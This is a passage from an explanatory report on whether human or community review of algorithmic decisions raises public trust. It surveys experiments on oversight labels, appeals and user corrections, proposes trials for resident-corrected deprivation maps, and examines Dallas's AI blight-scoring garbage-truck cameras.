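A direct test could compare reviewers' decisions with field surveys, as proposed earlier for map corrections. Residents, city officials and outsiders with no local knowledge would each review a random share of the same outputs. The researchers would count the errors each group fixed and the correct outputs it made wrong, with separate totals for facts visible from above and facts known only on the ground. If the hypothesis is right, residents should have the highest c / w on queues and floods, and about the same ratio as the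 other groups on roofs.

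## Do people trust a decision more when told that a human reviewed it?

In experiments, mentioning human involvement reassures people slightly in some cases and not at all in others. In one experiment, readers found a report less credible when its label said a human had supervised the AI that wrote it. People usually learn about human review from a line in a letter, so whether it reassures them depends on what they imagine the reviewer did.

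### How the experiments work

Participants usually read a vignette, a short description of an imaginary decision, and rate how fair or trustworthy the decision is. Researchers randomly vary one detail, such as whether an official checked the result. Everything else stays the same, so any difference in average ratings comes from that detail or from chance. For example, *People Perceive Algorithmic Assessments as Less Fair and Trustworthy* (Mok, Nanda and Anderson, 2023) found that people rated assessments by an algorithm lower than identical ones by a person.

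This method is good at measuring the effect of a few words, but less useful for learning how people react to decisions they have to live with. Someone who reads about a stranger's loan loses nothing if it is refused. A real applicant may phone the bank, wait a week for an answer and discover that the reviewer never opened the file. Researchers often write about a stranger on purpose, because people tend to consider a process fairer when they like its outcome. This makes the comparison cleaner, but it leaves out the anger or disappointment of people who are refused.

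Experiments of this kind are also a small part of the research. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 studies of public attitudes to AI, most of them covering Western and northern countries. Nearly 60 per cent were surveys and only 12 per cent were survey experiments. An ordinary survey can show that attitudes depend on the decision. The University of Southern Denmark's *Danes' support for AI in their interactions with the public sector*, for example, reports that a third of Danes would let an AI decide instantly on a building permit, and that support varies greatly with the type of case. But an experiment is needed to separate the effect of a human reviewer from everything else that people like or dislike about a service.

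### Visas and parking permits

Horvath, James and colleagues (2023), in *Citizens’ acceptance of artificial intelligence in public services*, surveyed 2,143 people in the UK in December 2019. Participants chose the AI system they preferred from each of five pairs for processing work visas and five pairs for parking permits. The researchers randomly varied several features of the systems at once, including accuracy, cost and how much of the decision officials made. This design, called a conjoint experiment, shows how much each feature matters compared with the others.

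For parking, about half of the participants read that officials had little discretion because permits depended on location. The rest read that officials had wide discretion because permits depended on need and caring responsibilities. The table shows, in percentage points, how much each feature changed a system's chance of being preferred.

| Feature | Visas | Parking, little discretion | Parking, wide discretion |
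|---|---|---|---|
| Officials make 25% of the decision instead of none | +1 | +1 | +4 |
| Officials make 75% of the decision instead of none | +4 | +3 | +1 |
| The algorithm is right 99% of the time instead of 80% | +18 | +15 | +11 |
| An application costs £100 instead of £10 | −8 | −18 | −18 |
| No appeal | −9 | −11 | −12 |
| No information about how the algorithm works | −3 | −5 | −3 |

People tended to prefer more human involvement, but accuracy and cost mattered much more. Horvath and colleagues also conclude that people wanted to limit officials to a quarter of the decision when discretion was wide. That would make sense if people feared favouritism, but the evidence is weak because the +4 behind this conclusion was not statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level. The +3 for the other kind of parking permit was not significant either, but the +4 for visas was.

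Participants also rated each system's fairness, and human involvement hardly affected those ratings. The headline of a University of Exeter press release, *Human input boosts citizens’ acceptance of AI and perceptions of fairness*, therefore overstates the effect on fairness.

The researchers found little sign that people would tolerate a worse system if officials were more involved, though they had expected this. People disliked an algorithm that was wrong one time in five about as much when officials made most of the decision as when officials made none of it. If people had thought of officials as a safeguard against the algorithm's mistakes, its accuracy should have mattered less when officials did more. The main exception was that, for parking permits involving little discretion, a high price put people off less when officials did most of the work, perhaps because people understood that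 staff cost money.

People also differed in how much they valued human involvement. Those who prefer to deal with an official in person or by phone chose visa systems with no human involvement 47 per cent of the time and systems with the most human involvement 54 per cent of the time. Horvath and colleagues found no such preference among people who like to use apps. Participants' knowledge of AI made no clear difference.

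These results are only indirect evidence about review. Participants read what share of a decision officials made, not that an official had checked a finished decision. Even the version with no human share mentioned an administrator who processed the application. In the visa task, UK residents judged a system that would decide about other people. They also saw each system's accuracy, which a real applicant would rarely know. Without that figure, people might rely more on an official's involvement as a sign of quality.

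### A right to appeal mattered more than oversight

Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, tested the effects of human oversight and appeals separately. They asked 267 people to read about Kim, a fictional customer whose loan application a bank had rejected. In some versions an algorithm made every decision, and in others a bank employee checked the cases in which the algorithm had low confidence. Depending on the version, Kim could do nothing about the rejection, object and send more information, or ask a new person to decide again. Participants then answered seven questions about the fairness of the process, such as whether it was consistent and whether Kim had a say.

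Both kinds of appeal clearly raised the fairness ratings, but human oversight did not. A Bayesian analysis found that the data were about seven times more likely if oversight had no effect than if it had one. Appeals raised the ratings by about the same amount whether or not an employee had overseen the original decision.

The UK experiment had a similar result. Removing the right to appeal reduced a system's chance of being selected by 9 to 12 points, at least twice as much as the largest share of human involvement increased it. People seem to care more about being able to challenge a bad decision than about whether an official helped make it.

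However, part of the appeal effect comes from how Yurrita and colleagues measured fairness. One of the seven questions asked whether Kim could get the decision corrected, and anyone who had just read that Kim could appeal would naturally say yes. The effect was by far the largest on that question. Ratings of Kim's chance to express a view also rose, from −1.84 without an appeal to −0.81 or −0.65 with one, on a scale from −3 to 3. Both scores are still negative, so participants thought Kim had little say even with an appeal.

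The finding that oversight had no effect is not conclusive either. The employee checked only doubtful cases, so readers could reasonably assume that nobody had looked at Kim's. But Yurrita and colleagues mention an earlier experiment in which a person supervised every decision, and it also found no clear effect on fairness. Their own experiment was designed to detect differences of about half a standard deviation, so it could easily have missed an effect as small as the one for visas.

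Another possible explanation is that a human reviewer reassures some people and worries others. In written comments, 75 of the 267 participants asked for more human involvement, including some who had read the version with oversight. But 39 thought algorithms helped remove human bias, and 47 liked the speed of a process without people. In an exploratory analysis, oversight also slightly lowered ratings of the bank's consistency and lack of bias.

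### When an official makes the final decision

A newer experiment on a public service gave the human a larger role and found more benefit. *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Yurrita, Verma and colleagues, 2025) based the experiment on a system that Amsterdam had designed, but not deployed, to find homes that owners were illegally renting to tourists. Some of the 223 people recruited online read that an AI would assess a reported home and that its verdict would trigger a warning letter. Others read that a civil servant would look at the AI's assessment and decide whether to send the letter.

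People rated the civil servant and the AI together as more capable and better-intentioned than the AI alone. An exploratory analysis suggested that they also saw the pair as having more integrity. Participants who gave higher ratings for ability and integrity tended to consider the process fairer, so Yurrita and colleagues infer that the civil servant may indirectly make the process seem fairer. This inference is less certain than the effect on the ratings, because people who already find a process fair may rate whoever runs it more highly.

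The researchers had first interviewed 21 people who rent out their homes and might one day get such a letter. Eight thought civil servants could correct the AI's errors, for instance when a database of licences was out of date. Others wanted someone they could talk to. One acknowledged that owners might lie, but said that with a civil servant "you still give the owner a chance to at least defend and argue." Yurrita and others also asked people who rent out their homes about contesting such decisions. These people wanted help understanding the decision, support in challenging it and clarity about who was responsible. A civil servant who only approved the AI's list would provide none of this.

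People may also value human involvement more when they can compare it with an alternative. Yurrita and colleagues describe an earlier study in which people preferred a human and an algorithm working together on complex decisions only when they could compare this directly with a human deciding alone. The UK participants always compared two systems, but someone who gets a letter from the city sees only one, so a preference found in side-by-side comparisons may have little effect on how people react to the letter.

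### What "human-supervised" suggests to readers

*Human in the Loop, or Perceived Oversight?* (*Psychology and Marketing*, 2026) describes two experiments with AI-generated investment research. In the first, participants read identical reports labelled as the work of a human, an AI whose workings were hidden, an AI whose workings were open to view, or an AI under human supervision. The labels had only small effects on credibility and none on how people invested. Participants found the report least credible when it was attributed to the human-supervised AI.

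One possible reason is that "supervised" suggests the AI can't be left alone but doesn't suggest that the supervisor is competent. The second experiment tested five things readers might infer from a report's source. One of these, the belief that "someone competent reviewed this work before I saw it", accounted for most of the link between the source and the report's credibility. A label that mentions a human may therefore add little credibility unless readers take it to mean that a competent person checked the work properly.

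As with the holiday rentals, the link does not prove that the belief came first, because readers who liked the report may have assumed that somebody competent had checked it. A family also can't ignore a decision to stop its aid the way investors can ignore a report they don't trust. Even so, the result suggests that public bodies should say who reviewed a decision and what that person checked, not just that a human reviewed it.

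### More confidence and less accuracy

Most of these experiments use imaginary decisions, so they cannot show whether people's trust matches the quality of the decisions. Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, used a task with known answers. They asked 292 people, just over half of them students at a technical university in Zurich, to predict how real American students had ranked in a maths test. Participants got nine facts about each student and chose between an estimate from an algorithm and one from another person. They knew that both sources were equally accurate on average. Some had to submit the estimate unchanged, while others could adjust it.

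| | Had to use the estimate | Could adjust it |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the algorithm over the other person | 66% | 73% |
| Confidence in their predictions, from 0 to 100 | 41 | 48 |
| Average error, in percentile ranks | 17.4 | 18.0 |

Being able to adjust the algorithm's estimates made people more willing to use it and more confident in the result, but it also made the estimates less accurate, by a small but statistically significant amount. More worryingly, participants were less likely to adjust the estimates that most needed it. They changed 60 per cent of the estimates with the largest errors and 64 per cent of the others, and their changes to the worst estimates were smaller. They had only the facts that the algorithm had already used, so they had little to help them spot a student who had done unexpectedly well or badly.

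These participants were the reviewers, so their greater confidence was in predictions they had helped to make. The experiment doesn't show how the public would react to a stranger's review, but it does show that a human in the loop can increase confidence while making the results worse. Participants also strongly supported human monitoring of algorithms in important decisions, with an average of 75 on a scale from "never" (0) to "always" (100). In *Putting a Human in the Loop*, their summary for Oxford Law Blogs, Sele and Chugunova conclude that the balance between uptake and accuracy depends on how reliable the system is and on the reviewer's expertise and information.

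### When is the extra trust unwarranted?

In their In-Mind essay about the two hospitals, Langer, Baum and Laux argue that a human's presence can make people trust an AI system more without improving anything. They see strong evidence that adding a human makes people more willing to accept AI, although the experiments above found mostly small or mixed effects. Most of the reasons they give for why people value a human have little to do with accuracy. The right-hand column below lists what would have to be true for each expectation to be justified.

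| What people may expect from a reviewer | When they are right to expect it |
|---|---|
| Preventing mistakes | The reviewer fixes more errors than they introduce |
| Considering individual circumstances | The reviewer has the relevant facts and enough time |
| Listening to arguments | People can reach the reviewer, who can change the decision |
| Explaining the decision | The reviewer understands how the system reached it |
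| Taking responsibility | A particular person or office must answer for mistakes |

A human reviewer can also reassure people by making a new technology feel familiar, much as a picture of a bank card does when someone pays by phone. This familiarity doesn't give them a good reason to trust the decision.

Langer, Baum and Laux are right that trust can rise when nothing has improved. But this extra trust is unwarranted only if the review doesn't provide what people expect from it, either because it is ineffective or because they misunderstand its purpose. A doctor who never improves a treatment plan may still be able to explain it. Patients then have good reason to trust the hospital more because they can ask questions, but not because they think the doctor has made the plan safer.

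People can misunderstand what reviewers did even when the review was useful. In the American school district with the AI-written stories, reviewers chose which stories to publish, and that was a good reason for trust. But some people may have trusted the stories for a false reason, because they thought the reviewers had rewritten them all.

How much people trusted the system to begin with also matters. Suppose a system is right 90 per cent of the time, but people expect only 85 per cent, and hearing that a human reviews its decisions raises their estimate to 92 per cent. The next table uses the cautious and bold reviewers from the previous section, along with one who approves everything.

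| Reviewer | Actual accuracy after review | People's estimate after hearing of the review | Error in their estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 91.3% | 92% | 0.7 points too high |
| Approves everything | 90% | 92% | 2 points too high |
| Bold | 87% | 92% | 5 points too high |

Before people heard about the review, they underestimated the decisions' accuracy by five points. The cautious reviewer makes the decisions more accurate, and people's trust ends up close to the right level. With the bold reviewer, trust rises while accuracy falls. The reviewer who approves everything is the hardest case, because people's estimate becomes more accurate although the review did nothing. *Human Trust in AI* (Irlenbusch, 2026), a survey of economic experiments, supports the view that trust should depend on how trustworthy a system is. By that standard, the extra trust in the reviewer who approves everything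 is unwarranted, because people would have raised their estimate just as much for the bold reviewer.

Researchers could test whether people make this distinction by describing different reviewers to different participants. One group would read about an official who has the original records, half an hour per case and the power to change the result. Another would read about an official who approves 300 cases a day and can't change any of them. If trust rose equally in both groups, people would be responding to the mere presence of a human. If it rose only in the first, an honest description of the review would prevent much of the unwarranted trust. The second result is plausible because readers in the investment experiments cared about competent review.

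People can also have good reasons, unrelated to accuracy, to want a human involved. Irlenbusch points out that resistance to AI may reflect principles such as dignity. For example, someone may accept that an algorithm would make fewer mistakes but still want a person to decide whether the city demolishes their home. Better accuracy figures would not address that objection, and neither would a human reviewer who approved everything.

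The reviewers in these experiments were officials, bank staff or unnamed supervisors, so the results do not show how people react when told that residents checked a decision. But the same misunderstanding could easily arise. People in Lagos voted on only a small part of the city's road-access map. If the city truthfully announced that residents had checked the map, the woman whose square the model marked high might assume that they had checked hers. She would have better grounds for her trust if the map showed how many residents had checked each square and how many had disagreed with the model.

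## Do people trust a system more after correcting it themselves?

Correcting a system may raise or lower people's trust in it, depending on what they correct and what happens next. In one experiment, people who fixed a program's mistakes trusted it less than people who only pointed them out. In others, people were much more willing to rely on a forecast once they could change it slightly, even though their changes often made it worse. Most of the participants were online workers or students with little at stake, unlike residents correcting a map of the place where they live.

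Research on fair procedure suggests that correcting a system should raise trust in it. *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2020) summarises two psychology studies from the 1990s. In one, team members trusted their leader more, and were more confident that the decision was right, when the leader considered their suggestions. In the other, people who had a say in a procedure trusted it more and thought it fairer. In both studies, however, trust fell when the people in charge ignored the input they were given. Asking residents for corrections and then ignoring them could therefore be worse than not asking.

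Correcting a system may also lower people's trust in it, even if nobody ignores the corrections. A resident may glance at the squares she agrees with and spend a minute on each one she has to fix. Afterwards she may remember mainly the mistakes. She could therefore feel respected by the project and still think less of its map.

### Redrawing boxes around faces

Honeycutt and colleagues asked 153 online workers to review 90 photographs in three rounds. Participants thought an AI system had drawn a box around every human face, but the researchers had placed the boxes by hand and made mistakes in 18 of the photographs. Everyone marked each photograph as right or wrong. About half also had to fix the mistakes by deleting boxes and drawing new ones. The researchers told this group that the system would learn from their corrections, and made them wait 45 seconds between rounds while it supposedly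 did so.

The corrections had no effect on the system. For some participants, its accuracy on the photographs rose from 70 to 90 per cent over the three rounds. For others, it fell from 90 to 70 per cent or stayed at 80 per cent. The researchers could therefore compare people who saw the system improve after their corrections with people who saw it get worse.

The people who made corrections trusted the system less than the others did, by a little under half a standard deviation, and gave lower estimates of its accuracy. The researchers had expected people to gain trust in a system that improved, but they found no sign that this difference depended on whether the system improved. People noticed improvement, and those who saw it were more likely than those who saw no change to think the system had used their corrections properly. But each combination of conditions had only about 25 people,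 so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit from visible improvement.

Both groups had to identify the system's mistakes, so noticing them can't explain the loss of trust. Honeycutt and colleagues suggest that fixing the mistakes made them more memorable, or that people found the work a nuisance. Another possibility is that the people who made corrections were disappointed, since only they thought the system was learning.

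### Does it matter whether people think the system is learning?

*Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2026) describes three further experiments. The first separated the effect of making corrections from the effect of believing that the system is learning. Its 107 participants reviewed the same kind of photographs, with the system's accuracy fixed at 80 per cent. Some only marked photographs right or wrong, while others also redrew the boxes. In each group, some were told that the system would learn from their answers, and the rest that researchers would use them for quality control.

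Believing that the system was learning made no significant difference to any result, but the belief was fairly weak. Participants told that the system would learn gave an average of 4.7 out of 7 when asked whether it used their feedback correctly.

People who redrew boxes were more likely to say that the system had got worse. Their estimates of its accuracy were also lower, but that difference narrowly missed statistical significance, and the difference in trust was not significant either. The researchers report in their abstract that corrections lowered both trust and perceived accuracy, but only the 2020 experiment clearly supports this. The newer experiment reuses the 2020 data for two of its four groups, so it is only partly an independent test. It also doesn't refute the earlier result, because if the real loss of trust were as large as in 2020, an experiment with 107 people would fail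 to detect it about a third of the time.

### Choosing words instead of fixing boxes

The other two experiments used a task with more room for opinion. A program decided whether short passages came from a history or a computer science textbook, and highlighted the five words that had influenced it most. Participants reviewed three rounds of 15 passages. One group gave no feedback, another corrected the program's decisions and rated the words it had highlighted, and a third did the same but also listed the words they thought most relevant. The two groups that gave feedback were told the program would learn from it. As before, it did not, and it was right 80 per cent of the time in every round.

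A passage has a correct source, but people can reasonably disagree about which five words reveal it. Honeycutt and colleagues expected that choosing the words would feel to participants more like teaching the program to think as they did than like correcting its mistakes.

The next table compares all four experiments. The figures in brackets show how much of the variation in people's answers each significant effect accounts for, on a scale from 0 to 1.

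| | 2020 | 2026, first | 2026, second | 2026, third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 153 online workers | 107 online workers | 144 online workers | 94 computing students |
| Task | Faces | Faces | Textbook passages | Textbook passages |
| Effect of richer correction on trust | Lower (0.049) | Not significant | Not significant | Not significant |
| Effect of richer correction on perceived accuracy | Lower (0.035) | Not significant (p = 0.050) | Not significant | Not significant |
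| Perceived accuracy over the rounds, when real accuracy was constant | Not reported separately | Fell (0.022) | Rose (0.166) | Rose (0.045) |

In both textbook experiments, people thought the program had become more accurate when it had not. Making corrections did not cause this, because people who gave no feedback perceived the same improvement. In the second experiment, everyone read the passages in the same order, so the later ones may have looked easier. The third experiment varied the order, and people still perceived an improvement, though a smaller one. Perhaps people grew used to the program's reasoning and became more willing to accept it.

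Honeycutt and colleagues think the two tasks gave different results because one had a single right answer and the other left room for opinion. This is plausible, but the tasks also differed in other ways. For example, the textbook program showed some of its reasoning, while the face system showed only its boxes. The researchers acknowledge that they never varied the room for opinion alone. The textbook experiments had only about 30 to 50 people per group, so they could have missed a loss of trust like the one in 2020.

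### A little control over a forecast

People seem to value corrections more when the corrections affect something they care about. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) paid people to predict how American students had ranked in a maths test, much as Sele and Chugunova did later. Participants could use their own forecasts or those of a statistical model, which they knew was wrong by 17.5 percentiles on average. The researchers varied how much people who chose the model could change its forecasts.

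| Changes allowed | Chose the model, first study (288 people) | Chose the model, second study (816 people) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32% | 47% |
| Any change to 10 of the 20 forecasts | 73% | – |
| Up to 10 percentiles on each forecast | 76% | 71% |
| Up to 5 percentiles on each forecast | – | 71% |
| Up to 2 percentiles on each forecast | – | 68% |

Having some control mattered far more than how much control people had. In a third study, with 818 people, those who could adjust the model's forecasts were more satisfied than those who couldn't, and those limited to changes of 10 percentiles were about as satisfied as those with complete freedom. When they later chose a method for a second round, 30 per cent of those who had been able to adjust forecasts took the model's forecasts unchanged, compared with 12 per cent of those who had started with no control. One reason may be that the people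 without control had made no forecasts of their own, so they had not found out how large their errors were.

The adjustments themselves did little to improve accuracy. In the first round of the third study, people who could change the forecasts freely made larger errors than people who had to accept them. Being able to adjust the forecasts improved accuracy in the first two studies only because it led more people to use the model instead of their own, worse forecasts.

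That benefit doesn't carry over to a deprivation map. A city will probably use the map whether or not the woman in Lagos approves of it, so her goodwill won't make the city's decisions more accurate. And if, as in the studies, people are as pleased with a little control as with a lot, a city could win their approval with token participation.

### Feedback with and without explanations

Smith-Renner, Fan and colleagues (2020), in *No Explainability without Accountability*, found that giving feedback can raise trust in a system while lowering opinions of its accuracy. They asked people to imagine sorting their boss's emails into messages about hockey and messages about baseball, with help from a model. Some participants gave the model no feedback, some corrected or confirmed its labels, and some suggested three useful words for each email. Half of the participants also saw an explanation: the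 three words that had most influenced the model. They ran the experiment with 180 people and a weak model that got 5 of the 20 emails wrong, then with another 180 and a better model that got 2 wrong.

With the weak model, both kinds of feedback raised trust, while explanations lowered it. The explanations often showed that the model had relied on unhelpful words, and participants especially disliked seeing this when they could not respond. Of those participants, 73 per cent said they would be frustrated if they had to use the model, compared with 23 per cent of those who suggested words and saw no explanation.

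People who suggested words also rated the weak model as less accurate than people who gave no feedback did. One possible reason they still trusted it more is that the accuracy question reminded them of the mistakes they had just seen, while the trust question asked whether they would rely on the model in future, after the researchers had promised to update it with their feedback.

Their optimism was reasonable. When the researchers applied each person's feedback to the weak model after the experiment, its accuracy rose from 76.5 per cent to an average of 86.2 per cent with the suggested words and 83.6 per cent with the corrected labels. But 53 per cent of those who had given no feedback, and so had no good reason to expect improvement, still thought the model would correctly label an email that it had previously got wrong.

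With the better model, people who were asked to suggest words but shown no explanation trusted the model less than people who were given neither an explanation nor a chance to suggest words. They had few mistakes to fix and couldn't see the reasoning they were supposed to improve. Some people who could only correct labels wanted to tell the model why it was wrong, much as participants at the Kisumu workshop wanted a comment box on the map.

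The University of Florida's *Keeping humans in the loop* describes an experiment in which people corrected AI-written descriptions of short videos. Models learned more from rewritten descriptions than from yes-or-no answers, but the extra effort tired participants, and their performance dropped over time. A mapping project that asks residents for detailed corrections may therefore get a better map, but irritate residents and have fewer of them take part.

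### Helping to decide what the algorithm should do

Some projects let people shape a system's goals as well as correct its mistakes. In *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) worked with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity whose volunteers drive donated food to organisations such as food pantries. The charity wanted an algorithm to recommend where each donation should go, and had to balance short drives against the needs of poorer areas.

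The 23 participants were staff, volunteers, food donors and people from the receiving organisations. Each chose between pairs of possible recipients, and a program used the choices to build a model of that person's priorities. The 15 people who completed all the sessions also wrote their own scoring rules, then picked whichever represented them better, the rules or the model. For each donation, every person's model ranks the possible recipients and gives more points to those it ranks higher. A weighted total of the points produces a list of 12 recommendations, and a member of staff chooses from it. Participants thought staff should have the most influence, so the staff's models got 46 per cent of the voting power.

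In interviews, participants said that involving several groups had increased their trust in both the algorithm and the charity. This trust had some basis. When the researchers ran the algorithm on 1,760 past donations, the half of the organisations that received least got about 20 per cent of the donations, compared with 5 per cent when staff chose the recipients, and the drives did not get longer.

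The interviews are weaker evidence that taking part caused the trust. There was no comparison group, and participants were speaking to researchers they had worked with for up to a year. One said he thought the algorithm was fair because he had come to know and trust the people building it. The families who ate the food took no part, so nobody knows whether they would have trusted the algorithm too.

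One volunteer trusted the charity less afterwards because she had seen that its staff gave less weight to poverty and access to food than she did. She still trusted the algorithm, because it combined everyone's views. She had learned something true about the staff's priorities, so her loss of trust was not a failure of the process.

### How might residents react?

Honeycutt and colleagues studied a factual task, locating faces, and a task that is partly a matter of opinion, choosing relevant words. Correcting a deprivation map involves both kinds, since residents check facts such as whether a road is paved and judge matters such as whether a street has adequate access. If Honeycutt and colleagues are right, residents should lose more trust when they correct facts. But a resident may care much more about a judgement on her street than an online worker cares about words in a textbook. She may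 resent a "highly deprived" label she disagrees with more than a missing road.

Residents also choose where to look. Suppose a map is right on 80 of 100 squares, and a resident checks 20, starting with those that look wrong. If she finds 12 mistakes, the map will seem right only 40 per cent of the time. In the experiments, everyone within a group reviewed the same items, so participants' choices could not skew their impressions in this way. A website could reduce the problem by showing her how the map performed on squares picked at random.

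She can also return to the website months later and see whether her corrections changed her square, whereas the online workers never used the system again. If her square hasn't changed and nobody has explained why, the research on ignored input suggests that she will trust the project less than if nobody had asked her. Explaining a refusal may help, although none of these experiments tested that.

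Showing how people voted may help as well. *AI and Collective Decisions* (2026) reports that, across four sets of rules for group decisions involving AI, participants' trust was lowest when they could neither express their views nor see the votes. When they could see how others had voted, they gave this as their main reason for accepting the process as legitimate. This is another reason for a map to show how many residents disputed each square. But some participants didn't accept majority support as a reason for a decision, so vote counts alone may not satisfy a resident who has been outvoted.

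Lower trust after a correction session can be a good result if residents had trusted the map too much. Higher trust is not always a good sign either. People in the textbook experiments saw progress where there was none, so residents who feel more comfortable with a map at their third workshop may only have become used to it.

### A trial of trust in a corrected map

None of the mapping projects described earlier reports comparing how trust changed among residents who corrected a map and residents who did not, though another community project may have done so. The nearest evidence is about satisfaction rather than trust. Indonesian villagers preferred aid lists chosen by the community, and IDEAtlas users liked its website.

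A trial could randomly assign neighbourhoods to three groups. All residents would see the same number of squares near their homes, picked at random so that they could not go straight to the mistakes.

| Group | What residents do | When they get a reply |
|---|---|---|
| Look | Look at the squares | No corrections to answer |
| Correct, early reply | Correct the squares | Before the final survey |
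| Correct, late reply | Correct the squares | Just after the final survey |

In each reply, the modellers would tell the resident whether they had accepted her correction, and why. Comparing the "look" group with the late-reply group would show the effect of making corrections, and comparing the two groups that make corrections would show the effect of getting an answer. Waiting for a reply is milder than being ignored, so the trial might understate the harm of ignoring people. But it would avoid the kind of deception that Honeycutt and colleagues used, which would be hard to justify with people whose services may depend on the map.

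In every group, half the residents would see a map of road surfaces and the other half would see a map of how adequate the access is. This would directly test whether facts and opinions affect trust differently.

Interviewers would ask residents the same questions before and after the sessions: how many of 100 squares they think are right, whether the city should use the map to decide which roads to pave, and how far they trust the project team and the city. Trust in the map and trust in the organisations need separate questions because they can differ. The volunteer in Pittsburgh trusted the algorithm but lost trust in the charity.

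For the road-surface map, surveyors could also visit a sample of squares to see how accurate it really is. Suppose they find that 79 per cent are right, and residents give these average estimates:

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residents who only looked | 90% | 89% | −1 point |
| Residents who made corrections | 90% | 82% | −8 points |

The effect of making corrections is −8 − (−1) = −7 points. Trust has fallen, but the estimate is now only 3 points too high instead of 11. A survey that measured only trust would miss that improvement. For the map of adequate access, ratings from other residents could replace the surveyors' visits, as in the accuracy test proposed earlier.

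The trial would have to be larger than most of these experiments. If it assigned individuals at random, it would need about 100 people per group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 0.4 standard deviations, slightly less than the loss of trust in 2020. Assigning whole neighbourhoods would take more people, because neighbours tend to have similar opinions. If 20 people took part from each neighbourhood, and differences between neighbourhoods accounted for 5 per cent of the variation in trust, each group would need about 200 people from ten neighbourhoods. Testing whether the effect differs between facts and opinions could take up to four times as many. A project with little money could therefore use one kind of map and first test whether replies to residents make a difference.

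## Does community review bring transparency and the power to change a decision?

Since April 2026, cameras on garbage trucks in Dallas, Texas, have photographed homes to find possible breaches of the city's property rules, such as high grass or debris. Software from the company City Detect gives each flagged property a "blight score" from 1 (least severe) to 4 (most severe), and city staff decide whether to write to the owner. TechSpot, using records obtained by the television station NBC 5, reports that the cameras flagged more than 21,000 properties and that the city had sent about 1,800 notices by early September.

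The number of notices then doubled within weeks. *Dallas AI Cameras Trigger Code Citations And Concerns* (Grace L., 2026), citing NBC 5 and a memo by the city manager, reports about 3,700 notices, roughly 300 further cases, and 57 citations at 34 properties. The city had aimed to send about 5,200 notices a year, and it sent about 70 per cent of that number in about five months.

Dallas staff review every detection before the city acts on it, but city documents describe no role for residents in that review. Dallas is therefore an example of how much residents can see and change when only officials do the reviewing.

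### What a homeowner in Dallas can see and contest

The day before the city council voted on the cameras, the directors of the two departments involved presented the plan to councillors. The slides, Christian and Gillespie (2025), in *Update on the Use of AI-Powered Camera Technology*, include the assurance that "there is a human in the loop for all actions". They also describe a web portal where staff can view the photographs, search a map and filter detections by severity. Homeowners have no such portal. The newsletter Popular AI (2026), in *Dallas AI blight score*, examined what they can do instead:

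| | City staff | Homeowner |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph of the property | Can open it in the portal | No clear right to see it |
| Blight score | Can sort properties by it | No clear right to see or dispute it |
| Order of review | Choose it, with the help of the scores | No part in it |
| Courtesy notice | Decide whether to send it | Can question it |
| Citation | Issue it | Can have a formal hearing |

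An owner could try an open-records request. In City of Dallas' *Follow-Up Responses to November 17, 2025, Quality of Life, Arts and Culture* (2025), a memo to councillors, an assistant city manager explained that City Detect holds the data and answers only requests that the city authorises. NBC 5 obtained the scores and notes on individual properties, so the city can release them. But an owner would have to know that the score exists and how to read it. Even journalists found that difficult. Gizmodo's *Big Brother on Wheels* reported that notices went to the owners of "lower-scoring properties", although a low score is better.

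The notices are confusing. The city manager wrote that "a courtesy notice is not a warning or a violation", and officials told NBC 5 that owners don't have to do anything. Yet one notice listed "violations identified", with a request to "correct the violations promptly to avoid further enforcement action". An owner who believes the letter may pay for repairs at once. Only people who have received a citation can have a formal hearing, so an owner who obeys a mistaken notice never gets a hearing.

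One owner, a real-estate broker, got a notice about chimney paint on a property with a score of 2. *Garbage Trucks Now Have AI Cameras To Score Your House* (Collins, 2026) describes the photograph as showing an ordinary chimney with slight discolouration. Staff had presumably reviewed and approved this detection. The slides shown to councillors list eight conditions for the software to detect, including graffiti, tyres and collapsing structures, but not chimney paint. They also mention an analysis of "housing condition", which might cover almost anything. If residents had reviewed the list before the council voted, they could have asked what "housing condition" meant.

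### What staff review leaves untouched

Even on the later count, more than 80 per cent of the flagged properties had received no notice. Staff may have rejected those detections as wrong, considered them too minor or not yet looked at them. If the city published how many fell into each group, residents could judge both the software and the reviewers.

The only available accuracy figure is unsourced and ambiguous. The trade website Kurrant says a four-day pilot flagged more than 3,000 possible violations with about 95 per cent accuracy. If that means 95 per cent of the flags were right, then at that rate about 1,050 of the 21,000 flagged properties had nothing wrong. But it could mean that the software judged 95 per cent of all homes correctly. Suppose 500 of 10,000 homes have a violation, and the software correctly judges 95 per cent of those homes and 95 per cent of the rest. It would flag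 475 homes correctly and 475 by mistake, so half of its flags would be wrong.

Careful staff can remove false alarms like these, but they can't find violations that the software missed, because they review only what it detected. For example, two streets might each have ten overgrown gardens. The cameras catch nine on the first street but only five on the second, where parked cars block the view. Even if staff review all 14 detections without a mistake, the first street gets nine notices and the second gets five.

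The scores also influence which homes staff look at first. City officials told NBC 5 that reviewers use the scores to choose which photographs to analyse and whom to notify, according to Jalopnik's *Dallas Installed AI Cameras On Its Garbage Trucks That Photograph Every House*. Under an earlier plan, which Popular AI found in an August 2025 briefing, staff would visit properties that scored 3 or 4, and those that scored 1 or 2 would get educational notices. A reviewer who rejects a wrong detection spares the owner a letter but doesn't change the ranking that put the home near the top of the list.

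Most detections were in the poorer south of the city. Collins puts the median household income in one heavily flagged postal area at about $41,000, compared with $70,500 for Dallas as a whole. *New investigation finds Dallas AI code enforcement cameras may target low-income neighborhoods* (Corning, 2026) reports NBC 5's finding that the citations fall disproportionately on owners who may not be able to afford repairs.

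This pattern doesn't prove that the software is biased. Poorer owners may have more violations because repairs cost money, or the software may wrongly flag older houses more often. The trucks may also have covered the south more often in the first months. Inspectors could find out by visiting a random sample of homes in the north and south, without knowing which ones the software had flagged. The old system, in which inspectors mostly responded to complaints, could have been unfair too, since some people complain about their neighbours more than others.

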